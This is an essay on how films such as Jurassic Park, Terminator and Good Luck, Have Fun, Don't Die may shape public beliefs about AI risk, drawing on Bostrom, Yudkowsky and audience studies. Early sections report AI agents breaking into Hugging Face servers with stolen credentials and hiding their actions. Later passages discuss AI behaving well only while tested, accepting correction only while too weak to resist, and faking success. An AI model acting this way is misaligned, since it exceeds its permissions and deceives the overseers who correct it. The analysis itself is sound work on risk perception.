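In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish compared rogue AI agents to the film's raptors, according to TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026). The gossip site summarized the likeness by saying that the agents are getting smarter, bolder and harder to contain. *Agentic Park*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the premise that Crichton was writing about systems failure, control and hubris, and that the dinosaurs were incidental. A 2024 personal blog post, *Will Artifical Intelligence be our Jurassic Park?*, makes the fullest comparison, going through the novel to look for parallels.

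The parallel with commercial haste is good. Hammond rushes because of his investors, and the blogger thinks AI companies are under even more pressure because they also have to beat one another, whereas InGen had a secret lead. The blogger also guesses that researchers at AI companies ask for more time and that executives overrule them, as Hammond overrules Wu, but offers no evidence of such conversations.

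The strongest parallel is how little the makers understand their creations. Arnold tells Hammond that tyrannosaurs get sick from the lagoon water, stegosaurs have blistered tongues, and hypsilophodontids get rashes, all for reasons nobody can explain. Wu admits that he can copy the DNA but has to wait for an animal to grow before he knows whether it works. AI developers similarly train a model on data and then run tests to discover what it can do. The blogger also compares the genetic code with the numbers inside a neural network, but that parallel is weak because many complicated things resemble each other to that extent.

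The parallel with InGen is weaker on regulation than it was. The blogger wrote that the United States had no rules on AI and planned none, just as InGen had settled in a country without rules on genetic engineering. However, WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 on vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks before their release. The parallel is also poor on secrecy, at least in the Hugging Face case. The parties to InGen's bankruptcy settlement, including its scientific advisers, signed a nondisclosure agreement, while OpenAI publicly blamed its own models for the break-in.

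A more important difference between the dinosaurs and AI systems is in planning. Raptors hunt in packs, and one in the film works out how to open a door, but no dinosaur understands what the park is for or how its keepers watch it. The OpenAI agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers. According to Antena 3's *BBC*, a Romanian account of a BBC article, they also tried to hide what they were doing from people. Malcolm could expose the surplus animals with one question because none of them was trying to fool the count. An AI system that knew about a test might behave well until it was over, so overseeing one is harder than the animal count suggests.

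Dinosaurs also multiply slowly, because each new one has to hatch, eat and grow. Software with access to suitable computers could copy itself in minutes, even across an ocean. Unlike the dinosaurs, however, AI can help defend against its own kind. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told WTOP News that the abilities that let language models attack computer systems also let them analyse threats and build defences.

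Finally, the disaster in *Jurassic Park* is small. Five people die in the film. In the novel, fewer than twenty people witness the events and only a handful survive. The Costa Rican air force then bombs the island, and the outside world hardly notices. People can recover from the failure because they are still far more capable than the animals, an advantage they would not have over AI after a takeover. Malcolm insists in a speech that nothing people do can endanger the planet, although it might endanger people themselves, but Crichton doesn't make that larger danger part of the plot.

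Someone who took the story as a model for AI might therefore learn to distrust a company's assurances but not to fear extinction. Joan, the pharmacist, could leave the cinema more in favour of outside safety tests, with no reason to change her estimate of 10 percent.

### The "Jurassic Park effect" in biotechnology

Crichton meant the book as a warning about genetic engineering, and people have used it in debates about the subject ever since. When Colossal Biosciences announced plans in 2021 to bring back the woolly mammoth, commentators immediately mentioned the film, as Jürgens and Jhou recount in *From Jurassic Park to Dreams of AI Doom* (2026). Journalists describe such projects as a real-life Jurassic Park. Critics and scientists both repeat Malcolm's complaint in the film that Hammond's scientists asked whether they could do it but never whether they should.

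Deborah Scott's *The Jurassic Park Effect* (2016) describes how people use *Jurassic Park* almost as an argument against caution in debates on synthetic biology, the attempt to redesign living things as engineers design machines. They mention the film to show that science has not got that far yet, so nothing needs to change. During talks on the Cartagena Protocol, an international treaty on genetically modified organisms, negotiators rejected a proposal to cover genetic material from fossils or revived organisms, saying that *Jurassic Park* was "good fiction" but not reality.

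Scott also noticed that dinosaurs make other projects to revive lost species look harmless. In a talk on de-extinction, the science writer Carl Zimmer brought up the film, explained that reviving dinosaurs was impossible and offered an extinct giant manatee instead. Some people use the film to accuse scientists of arrogance, and others use it to accuse the public of believing a scary story. Scott loves the film but thinks it has become a shortcut that closes off discussion. The New Atlantis essay similarly complains that the film's fame makes it easy to dismiss any warning about a new technology as a cliché.

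These writers observed how people talk, but none of them measured a change in opinion. A headline about a real-life Jurassic Park is good evidence that the editor expects readers to know the story (premise 2 of the argument about AI films), but not that the story changed what they believe (premise 3). Jürgens and Jhou claim that the film has influenced public expectations and ethical anxieties, but they support this with examples of people citing it. Showing an effect would take an experiment, or at least surveys like those on science fiction and gene editing. The treaty talks come closest to a practical consequence, though the negotiators may have used the film to justify a decision they would have made anyway.

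Viewers may not learn the lesson Crichton intended. The New Atlantis essayist saw the film just after first grade, came away thrilled by science and carried a Jurassic Park lunchbox throughout second grade. Feng Zhang, who helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, saw it as a young teenager. Scott reports that the film helped Zhang realise that biology might be a programmable system.

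## Time-travel and time-loop films, where catastrophe can be retried

Characters in time-travel films can go back after a catastrophe, unlike Hammond in *Jurassic Park*, but how much this helps depends on the film's rules. Some get a single trip to a past they can change, some visit a past that is fixed, and some relive the same day repeatedly.

### Three kinds of time travel

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet and the human rebels each send one machine back to the 1990s. The rebels' machine tells Sarah Connor which engineer's work will lead to Skynet and when the war will begin, and she uses this information to destroy the research in time. She has a warning that nobody in the real world could have, but she has no time machine, so she could not try again if she failed.

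In Terry Gilliam's *12 Monkeys* (1995), nobody can change the past. A virus has killed five billion people, and the survivors live underground. Their scientists send a prisoner, James Cole, back to the 1990s to trace the virus in its original form, which would help them find a cure. They don't expect him to prevent the outbreak, but Cole comes to hope that he can. He chases the man carrying the virus through an airport, and the police shoot Cole dead. He had seen the shooting as a boy and dreamed of it all his life without knowing it was his own death.

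In Doug Liman's *Edge of Tomorrow* (2014), William Cage, an army publicist with no combat experience, dies soon after landing in France to fight alien invaders. The blood of an unusual alien soaks him as he dies, and he wakes on the previous day with his memories intact, as he does after every later death. He learns where each alien will appear and becomes an expert soldier, while no one around him remembers the earlier attempts. The aliens have been winning because they have the same power. Their leader restarts the day whenever one of the unusual aliens dies, so they already know what the human generals will do next.

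### *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*

Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which reached American cinemas in February 2026, applies the time loop to AI. One evening, an unnamed man (Sam Rockwell) walks into a Los Angeles diner wearing what he says is a bomb. There are 47 people inside, according to Slant Magazine's *‘Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die’ Review*. He tells them that he comes from a future in which an artificial superintelligence has destroyed humanity, and that he needs volunteers to prevent it. This is his 117th attempt. After each failure he has travelled back to the same evening and recruited a different group. He has to find "the precise combination" of customers, according to the synopsis on Apple TV's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* page.

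A nine-year-old boy is building the AI in a house a few blocks away. The Man wants to install safety protocols, which people will not work out for another half century, before the boy gives the AI full autonomy. He does not hope to stop the AI from existing. Billy Stevenson's *Verbinski*, a film blog post, quotes the Man's view that superintelligence is "an inevitability in all timelines".

Most of the recruits have already lost something to technology. Mark and Janet teach teenagers who never look up from their phones. Susan lost her son in a school shooting and bought a clone of him that recites advertisements. Ingrid is allergic to phones and Wi-Fi, and her boyfriend has left her to live in virtual reality.

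Gunmen and phone-controlled teenagers attack on the way, and several of the group die. In a hidden room, the survivors find the boy on top of a heap of electronic waste. He is a clone, and the AI is already using him to upgrade itself. It reveals to Ingrid that she is the Man's mother and offers her an escape into virtual reality, but she refuses and plugs in the protocols. The danger seems to be over. Mark and Janet turn out to be alive, and the teenagers are normal again. The Man finds this too perfect and leaves for the past. Ingrid then realises that the AI has trapped her in a simulation. Back in the diner, the Man sits down with an earlier Ingrid, who has never met him, and explains his new plan to give everyone in the world her allergy.

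Critics mostly liked *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*. In early October 2026, Rotten Tomatoes showed favourable reviews from 82 percent of 237 critics and an audience score of 84 percent. Cinemagoers surveyed by the polling firm CinemaScore gave it a more lukewarm B. Both audience figures come from people who had chosen to see the film.

The film lost money in cinemas, earning $9.7 million worldwide after costing $20 million to make. At $10 a ticket, that would be just under a million admissions. SlashFilm reports that every major studio declined to buy it before the small distributor Briarcliff Entertainment took it on. Others have seen it at home, and by June Mathai (2026), in *Sam Rockwell's 2026 Time Travel Sci-Fi Thriller Is A Must-Watch On Hulu*, was recommending it to people who had missed it. Even so, with such a small cinema audience, it is unlikely to have moved national opinion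 by itself. It is more useful as a clear example of what a time loop does to the problem of AI risk.

### Why a real catastrophe allows no retry

People have usually learned to manage dangers by suffering from them first. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists car accidents, epidemics, Chernobyl and the world wars among its examples. Such disasters have happened many times, and trial and error in dealing with them has shaped people's attitudes to risk. Bostrom calls this trial-and-error approach unworkable for existential risks. Extinction would leave nobody to learn the lesson. If people permanently lose control of their future, many may survive, but they cannot use what they have learned to undo the loss.

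In an example much like his paperclip machine, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant computer to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. With an ordinary computer, that person would have seen the mistake and reworded the request.

Bostrom concludes that people have to foresee existential risks and pay for precautions before a disaster proves the need for them. He adds that people may find these risks hard to take seriously because they have never witnessed an existential disaster.

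An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies rejects this way of thinking. It argues that people are neither powerful enough to build something that could annihilate humanity nor too weak to recover from their design errors. If so, people could still do better after a terrible accident with AI. But humanity's record of recovering from its mistakes is poor evidence for the claim, because any civilisation that can look back on its history, even one about to make a fatal mistake, has survived everything so far.

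Bostrom himself notes that people can sometimes learn from a milder version of a disaster. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of one that would destroy our species. AI developers can likewise learn from failures far short of catastrophe, such as the Hugging Face break-in. But these lessons will protect them later only if more powerful systems fail in similar ways. A system too weak to take over might accept correction because resisting would be futile, and its developers might not discover this until they had built one strong enough to succeed. People can therefore use trial and error to address many lesser failures, but cannot count on it to prevent a takeover.

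Time-travel films leave somebody alive after the catastrophe, because otherwise there would be nobody to send back. The Man grew up in a bunker where his mother hid him from the machines, and the scientists in *12 Monkeys* live underground.

The Man also arrives with a finished set of safety protocols that took people another fifty years to develop. He only has to get a USB stick containing them past some gunmen and into the right port, which is dangerous but much simpler than developing the protocols. Researchers in the real world would have to find reliable protocols themselves before anyone built a system that needed them.

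### What 117 attempts are worth

In *Sam Rockwell Amusingly Battles an AI Apocalypse*, a review for the Associated Press, Coyle describes the Man's method as a "numbers game" and hopes that films about AI will work the same way, since eventually one will get through. Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. If each of the 117 attempts had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would be 0.98^117, or about 9 percent, so the chance of at least one success would be about 91 percent.

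Someone with the same plan and no time machine would succeed 2 percent of the time. The Man has the same odds on each attempt, and he does better only because he can try again after failing.

The 91 percent figure is also the chance of success before the first attempt. After 116 failures, the Man's chance on his 117th visit to the diner is still 2 percent under these assumptions. He should probably estimate it lower, because 116 straight failures would happen only about one time in ten if each attempt had a 2 percent chance, but would be certain if the plan could never work. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now see only about a 9 percent chance that the plan can work at all.

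All this assumes that the Man learns nothing, but he remembers every attempt. Memory could help him avoid plans that have failed, or get better at carrying plans out, as Cage does in *Edge of Tomorrow*. The table compares his chances of having succeeded at least once. In the middle column, he has 50 possible plans, exactly one of which works, and he crosses each one off as it fails. In the last column, his chance on each attempt starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every failure.

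| Attempts | No learning | Crossing off failed plans | Improving with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| 35 | 51% | 70% | 73% |
| 50 | 64% | 100% | 90% |
| 117 | 91% | 100% | over 99.9% |

Even a small improvement after each failure soon makes a large difference. With practice, the Man passes 91 percent after 52 attempts instead of 117. However, all three columns are the same on the first attempt, so learning quickly does not help the Man if the first failure kills everyone.

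Ruling out failed groups would not help him much in the diner, because there are too many possible groups. He takes seven people with him on the 117th attempt, and there are about 63 million ways to choose seven people from 47, so in 117 attempts he could try roughly two in every million. He therefore has to work out why a group failed. He seems to have done so at the end of the film, when he goes straight to Ingrid because her allergy has given him the idea for a different plan.

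The Man also has to know whether an attempt failed before he can learn from it. The AI shows him a false victory, and he would have stopped trying if he had believed it. Hammond made a similar mistake when he trusted a count that always came to 238. In *Edge of Tomorrow*, the aliens give Cage a false vision to mislead him about where their leader is hiding. Even unlimited attempts may not be enough against an opponent that can fake the result. It is also hard to tell when the Man's 117th attempt went wrong. Bui reports in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die's Cliffhanger Ending Was Intentional* that Verbinski would not say whether the group was already inside a simulation before they reached the boy's house.

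After the Man leaves, the film stays with Ingrid as an ambulance takes her away, which suggests that her evening continues without him. If every failed evening continues, the 91 percent is the Man's chance of eventually reaching a world that survives. The customers in any particular diner still have a 2 percent chance, and he leaves them behind if the attempt fails.

### What the stories may teach about agency

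Critics disagree about the message of *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*. Stevenson thinks the film shows that the most people can do is keep returning to the brink of disaster. Slant Magazine calls it nihilistic. BFI's review concludes nearly the opposite, that the dominance of generative AI is far from certain. These are critics' readings, like the ones that follow, and not evidence of what audiences took from the film.

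The Man thinks that superintelligence is bound to arrive, but he also thinks that people can contain it, or he would not keep coming back. A viewer could easily remember only the first belief, especially since the protocols appear to fail. In Inverse's *Gore Verbinski’s Apocalyptic Warning Against AI*, Verbinski says that those who are neither in denial nor afraid have to "surf this tsunami that's coming", which suggests that AI's arrival can't be stopped. But he told Bui that there is more work to be done and that audiences should "join the revolution".

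The *Terminator* series went through a similar change. At the end of *Terminator 2*, the war may never happen, but in *Terminator 3* (2003) a machine tells Sarah's son that they only postponed it, and the war begins. A viewer who thinks disaster is inevitable has as little reason to support precautions as one who thinks it is impossible. Joan, the pharmacist, could raise her estimate of extinction from 10 percent to 20 percent and stop believing that safety tests are worthwhile.

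Another possible lesson is that preventing a catastrophe is a job for one exceptional person. Cage is the only soldier who remembers the previous attempts, and nobody else can do much without him. The Man does need a group, and Verbinski deliberately fills it with ordinary people, but they can do nothing until he arrives with the protocols. No government or company helps them, and the police shoot one of them dead.

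Bostrom, by contrast, describes protection from existential risk as a global public good. Everybody benefits from it, including those who pay nothing, so markets may provide too little of it and countries may have to act together. Negotiations over who should pay would be hard to make into an engaging film, but a viewer who expects a hero could worry about the danger without seeing anything for voters or legislators to do.

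The loop could make viewers either more cautious or more complacent. Bostrom thinks fiction can help people imagine existential disasters, although he suspects it is biased towards happy endings. A time-loop film can show the world ending many times and still finish with hope. Some viewers may feel that there will always be another chance. Others may notice that the Man fails more than a hundred times even though he already has the solution, and conclude that people who don't yet have one should not expect to succeed at the first attempt.

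A cautious viewer would want failures to happen where they can do little harm, for instance in tests on weaker systems that people can still shut down. The ending of *Edge of Tomorrow* comes close to this. Cage loses his power to restart the day after a blood transfusion, so he knows he cannot repeat the final attack, and he wins only because he has practiced over many repeated days.

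## How a film could change what people think of a risk

A time-loop film could leave its viewers more cautious about AI or more complacent, and the plot alone doesn't determine which. Premise 3 of the argument about AI films is that knowing the familiar pattern changes what people believe about real AI, or how much it worries them. Researchers have proposed at least five ways this could happen. These explanations differ on who should change most and for how long, so studying the right people can help tell them apart.

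| Mechanism | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Years of viewing shift what people take the world to be like | The more people watch, the more they change, and one film makes little difference |
| Narrative transportation | Absorption in a story makes viewers argue less with its message | Among people who see the same film, the most absorbed change most |
| Priming | Something just seen or mentioned colours the next judgement | The change follows a reminder and soon fades |
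| Availability heuristic | People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | Vivid scenes raise the estimated likelihood of the events they show |
| Story templates | A familiar plot shapes the futures that people describe | Even people who never saw the film use its plot |

Several of these could operate at once.

### Heavy viewers and absorbed viewers

The communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation theory in a project on American television that began in 1967. They explain it in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). They first look for recurring patterns in television drama, and by 2000 they had coded more than 2,400 programmes. They then ask people questions to which television and the real world suggest different answers, and compare heavy and light viewers from the same demographic groups. In an example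 from the textbook outline *A First Look*, heavy viewers thought that 5 percent of society worked in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1 percent.

Cultivation theory doesn't fit films about AI well. Gerbner and his colleagues study the whole output of television over many years, and they distrust studies of single genres because people who watch a lot of one genre tend to watch a lot of everything. Later researchers have nevertheless applied the theory to science fiction alone. Cultivation also depends on a consistent message. If AI is a villain in only about half of the films it appears in, decades of viewing might not teach people that AI is hostile. It might teach them that AI has a personality and feelings, since filmmakers almost always humanise it.

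It is also hard to show that viewing causes the belief. Living on a dangerous street may make someone both fear crime and stay in to watch television. Gerbner and his colleagues call the question of which comes first misleading and irrelevant, because people are born into a world full of television, and viewing both shapes their outlook and is part of how they live. That is a fair answer for describing a culture, but it leaves premise 3 unproven.

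A film could change a viewer's beliefs in a single evening through narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) reports an experiment with 97 participants in which the more absorbed people were in a story, the more their beliefs agreed with it and the better they thought of its protagonists. Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily", and discuss lower resistance to persuasion as one possible reason. For example, a viewer who is frightened for Sarah Connor is probably not questioning whether a defence computer could become conscious.

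Absorption in a film could shift a viewer's opinion in either direction. If it makes people like the protagonists more, *Terminator 2* could leave its most absorbed viewers fonder of robots, because one of its heroes is a robot. People may also become absorbed more easily in a story that fits what they already believe, so a link between absorption and belief doesn't necessarily mean that the story changed anyone's mind. Some stories don't persuade at all. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, a study of fiction about conspiracies, found no persuasive effect.

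### Reminders and vivid scenes

Priming can work without years of viewing or absorption in a story. Suppose Joan glances at a newspaper picture of the Terminator just before a pollster calls. She might put the risk at 13 percent instead of 10, then return to 10 the following week. If priming is the main mechanism, an editor's choice of picture affects poll answers more than Cameron's film does, and so does a pollster's mention of robots early in the questionnaire.

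Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the effect could be large. In a 2007 essay on the site Read the Sequences, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he claims that glimpsing one word can strongly influence people's estimates of probability, and he asks how much havoc a two-hour film could cause. He cites no study for this claim about priming, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming results. A longer stimulus also doesn't necessarily have a longer-lasting effect. Even if the film did shift a viewer's estimate of the risk on the way out of the cinema, priming gives no reason to expect a shift a year later.

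The availability heuristic has better experimental support. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviews this evidence. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to recall. In a 1978 study, participants made a similar mistake about causes of death. They judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated strongly with the deaths that two newspapers had reported (0.85 and 0.89).

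But the newspapers were reporting real deaths, and nobody has seen an AI takeover. The only examples people can recall are fictional, and it isn't clear that people count these when they judge the risk. If they do, films should raise their estimates, but otherwise they have no examples to draw on, and the availability heuristic should lead them to underestimate the risk. Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate extinction risks in general for this reason. He compares extinction with flooding, where people who have lived through small floods treat the worst recent one as the limit of what can happen, and turn down insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily.

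If films raise people's estimates of a risk through availability, the effect should be fairly specific to the kind of event shown. The nuclear explosions in *Terminator 2* should make a nuclear war started by machines seem more likely, but have much less effect on how likely an AI-designed pathogen seems. A pollster who asked only about "AI risk" in general would miss the difference.

### Why a film is poor evidence

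Yudkowsky complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He uses the term "generalising from fictional evidence" for drawing conclusions about the real world from made-up stories.

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Studios make films about hostile machines because audiences pay to see them, and they would do so whether or not real machines were going to be hostile. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that someone would make *The Terminator* in a world where AI will cause human extinction, and the same chance in a world where it won't. Joan, who starts at 10 percent, should then still be at 10 percent after learning that the film exists:

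(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.10

Yudkowsky argues that people treat the *Terminator* films as a historical precedent, as though an AI had once started a nuclear war on some other planet and the only question was whether it would happen here. He doesn't accuse them of mistaking the films for prophecies, and points out that nobody who had seen them hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He admits to having treated fiction as precedent himself. Somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to argue that connecting brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending a fictional character's performance.

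A film may influence how people judge a risk even when they know it is fiction. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 15 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 15 and 45 in the group that saw 65, even though the wheel's number seemed random. Psychologists call this anchoring. Yudkowsky thinks a whole film should influence people even more than a wheel does. This is a guess, because he cites no experiment in which people watched a film. The wheel also gave participants the kind of number they had to estimate, whereas *The Terminator* doesn't give a probability.

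Yudkowsky's better point is that someone who asks whether AI will keep us in pods, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one future out of an enormous number for no reason. He measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. If the pods are one of 2^100 equally likely futures, 98 bits would narrow the field to four, and two more would settle the question. Someone who starts with the pods has skipped nearly all the evidence needed to single them out. The numbers are only illustrative, but the mistake is common. Answering "no, it won't be like *The Matrix*" doesn't correct it, because people are still discussing who would win a war with the machines and haven't asked what other kinds of machine they might build.

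Films also persuade through detail, even though each added detail makes a scenario less likely. At a forecasting conference, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, since it requires an invasion as well as a suspension of relations, but the second group gave the higher estimate. A screenwriter has to add dozens of such details. Yudkowsky notes that people also underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If a disaster could occur in seven independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 52 percent. A vivid film about one of the seven could therefore lead a viewer to overestimate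 that one and underestimate the total risk.

### Dangers that make bad films

Bostrom had already described a related problem in 2002, which he called good-story bias. He argued that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, they will overestimate how likely the futures that make good stories are, because those feel familiar.

Bostrom suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. People may then dismiss it as far-fetched only because they have never seen it in a film.

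Anyone who suspects she has this bias should lower her estimates for dramatic futures and raise them for dull ones. Suppose Joan's 10 percent consists of 8 points for a war with robots and 2 for everything less cinematic. After correcting for the bias, she might put 2 on the war and 12 on the rest, for a total of 14. Bostrom thinks the correction could raise the total. If it does, films have been making people underestimate existential risk. Finn's complaint that fiction inflates fear of the wrong thing could also be true, since the same films could lead people to overestimate the risk of a robot war and overlook the dangers that nobody wants to film.

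Bostrom presents the bias as a hypothesis and doesn't measure it. Joan also can't use it to work out how far to adjust, since a future isn't likely just because it is dull. She would need evidence about the dangers themselves to know whether 12 percent was reasonable.

### What a story can still teach

In *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, a reply to Yudkowsky, LessWrong contributor Wei Dai agrees that fiction can't provide much evidence but thinks it can provide insight. People overlook possibilities that a perfect reasoner would already have considered, and a story can draw their attention to one that deserves some probability. For example, someone who assumed that a machine could do harm only by breaking down or hating people might learn from Clarke's account of HAL that contradictory orders could also make it dangerous, though she still wouldn't know how often that happens.

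One reader commented that the liquid-metal assassin in *Terminator 2* gave an early idea of a machine that pursues a goal efficiently, but added that a real one would have killed John Connor as soon as it had a clear line of sight, and that Skynet could have sent a bomb instead. This seems a sensible way to use a film, since the reader took an idea from it without accepting the plot as realistic. Another commenter objected that in a sane world people would ask directly what could happen instead of starting from what makes an entertaining story. That is true, but many people will never read a serious analysis of AI risk, and a film may be the first place they meet the idea.

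Yudkowsky and Wei Dai's underlying disagreement is about whether storytellers are good at choosing which possible futures to depict. If they choose no better than chance, a film wastes the viewer's attention on one future out of countless others. Films about AI have a mixed record. The conflict in HAL's instructions in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is close to a fault that researchers worry about, while the human power plant in *The Matrix* makes no sense as engineering. A viewer can't tell from a film alone whether its scenario is plausible.

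### Plots that people know without seeing the film

A film can also affect people who never watch it. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) quote a student who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another student had no interest in science fiction but knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. Vicsek and Pinter argue that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have given people a ready-made plot, turning points and roles for talking about the future.

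The effect of story templates is hard to test because films can also influence people who haven't seen them. A survey that compared viewers of *The Terminator* with everyone else could find no difference even if the film had changed how both groups think. A researcher would need to compare them with people in a similar country where the story was unknown. Vicsek and Pinter had no such comparison, but they listened closely to how people describe the future.

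Interviewers spoke to 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They held half the interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was taking a STEM degree or working in IT. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student actually expected.

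Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. Only 15 said they liked the genre, so at least 35 students brought it up without saying they liked it. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also mentioned it unprompted. About a third of the students used a science fiction title as shorthand. When asked to describe a bad distant future, one woman answered, "Like the Matrix!"

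These figures are good evidence for premise 2, that the public knows the pattern, at least among students like these. They are weaker evidence that films influence what people think, because a person can mention a film to reject it, or as shorthand when the listener has heard of it too.

The sample is also small and unrepresentative, and Vicsek and Pinter say their findings cannot be generalised statistically. They suggest young, educated people may fear AI less than others and may have seen more dystopian stories. The Hungarian setting may matter less than one would expect, because Hollywood dominates science fiction in Hungary and no student mentioned a Hungarian work.

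### What people can imagine and what they expect

The students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. One man described a world in flames, with people running away and fighting robots, then said this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. The students had more trouble describing good futures. Many offered a sentence or two about better healthcare and education, or imagined robots that would cook and clean. Very few could think of a film to draw on. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and some who said the opposite seemed to be trying to stay optimistic.

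Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and attribute it to the stories available to people. They worry that people who can picture only disasters will struggle to debate what they want from AI. They suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Their explanation is plausible, but ruin may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever films people have seen. The interviews included no group that grew up on cheerful films about AI, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

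The students mostly distinguished between futures they could imagine and futures they expected. One woman first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she decided that things would not turn out that way. Only two students called science fiction highly realistic, and only six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought that the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously. They thought the terrible futures were unlikely and that a mildly pleasant one, with robots helping around the house, was more achievable.

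This result doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of the availability heuristic, which predicts that people will think the futures they picture most easily are the most likely. The students pictured catastrophe most easily but expected convenience. They had time to reflect, though, and a person answering a quick poll might go with the first image that came to mind. The students might also have given catastrophe an even lower probability if they had never heard of Skynet. Yudkowsky says that viewers don't believe the film but that it comes easily to mind, and the results fit that description rather well. They support his stronger claim, that the film distorts estimates of probability, much less clearly.

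A few students found the films so negative that they came to think better of AI. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect. They also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot, but this needs separate evidence.

### A danger for some other century

When students accepted that something like the films could happen, they typically placed it 100 to 200 years away. This temporal distancing lets a person agree with every step of the argument for AI risk and still see no reason to act now. Hubinger, by contrast, was talking about the next ten years.

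The date in a poll question affects the results. Joan's pollster asked about extinction "this century". A student who was sure that machines would wipe out humanity in 150 years could truthfully put the chance at zero, and would look like someone who had never taken the idea seriously. Without the date in the question, the same student would look like one of the most alarmed people in the country.

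Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem far off, and they fear that vivid, distant dangers draw attention away from present ones such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. But they didn't ask students to rank AI against other problems, so the effect on priority is an inference. The interviews also covered the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged students to give distant dates. Some students may have given a distant date as an honest, if poor, forecast based on how fast the technology was moving, rather than as a way to avoid the subject.

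The films seemed to matter less in the second set of interviews. In 2021 and 2022, several students had used nothing more advanced than a digital assistant such as Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and whether AI makes fair decisions. Students in the earlier interviews had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever, but that assumption had largely disappeared by 2024.

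Using the tools affected students differently. Some thought the films looked exaggerated now that they had tried AI themselves, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently. News coverage of AI also grew between the two sets of interviews, so using the tools may not explain all of the difference between them, and with thirty students in each set, some of it could be chance. The students were comparing Skynet with a chatbot that helped with their essays, as the last interviews took place more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

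## Studies of science fiction viewing and attitudes to AI

The students in Budapest said a lot about how films had influenced them, but the interviews had no comparison group. Other researchers have looked for an effect in two ways. Some survey many people about what they watch and what they think of a technology, then look for a correlation. Others show people a story, or remind them of one, and compare their answers with those of people who were given something different. The outcomes measured range from comfort with robots to opinions on political violence. None of the studies described here tested whether a film made anyone think human extinction more likely.

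### Surveys of viewers

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, surveyed 132 visitors to a Secret Cinema event in London in June 2010 and another 155 people online. Secret Cinema sells tickets without revealing the film. Visitors to this event could meet a robot that imitated their facial expressions, and they completed the survey before entering its room. Participants marked which of 12 robot films they had seen and answered 11 questions from a standard scale of negative attitudes to robots, which covers unease about interacting with robots, about emotions in those interactions and about robots' influence on society.

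People who had seen more of the films were less negative about robots (a correlation of 0.28). At that strength, about 59 out of 100 people who had seen more of the films than the typical participant would also like robots better than the typical participant, compared with 50 if there were no connection. Riek and colleagues classed half of the films as showing robots in a bad light, including *The Terminator* and *2001*. Neither of those two was significantly linked to attitudes toward robots.

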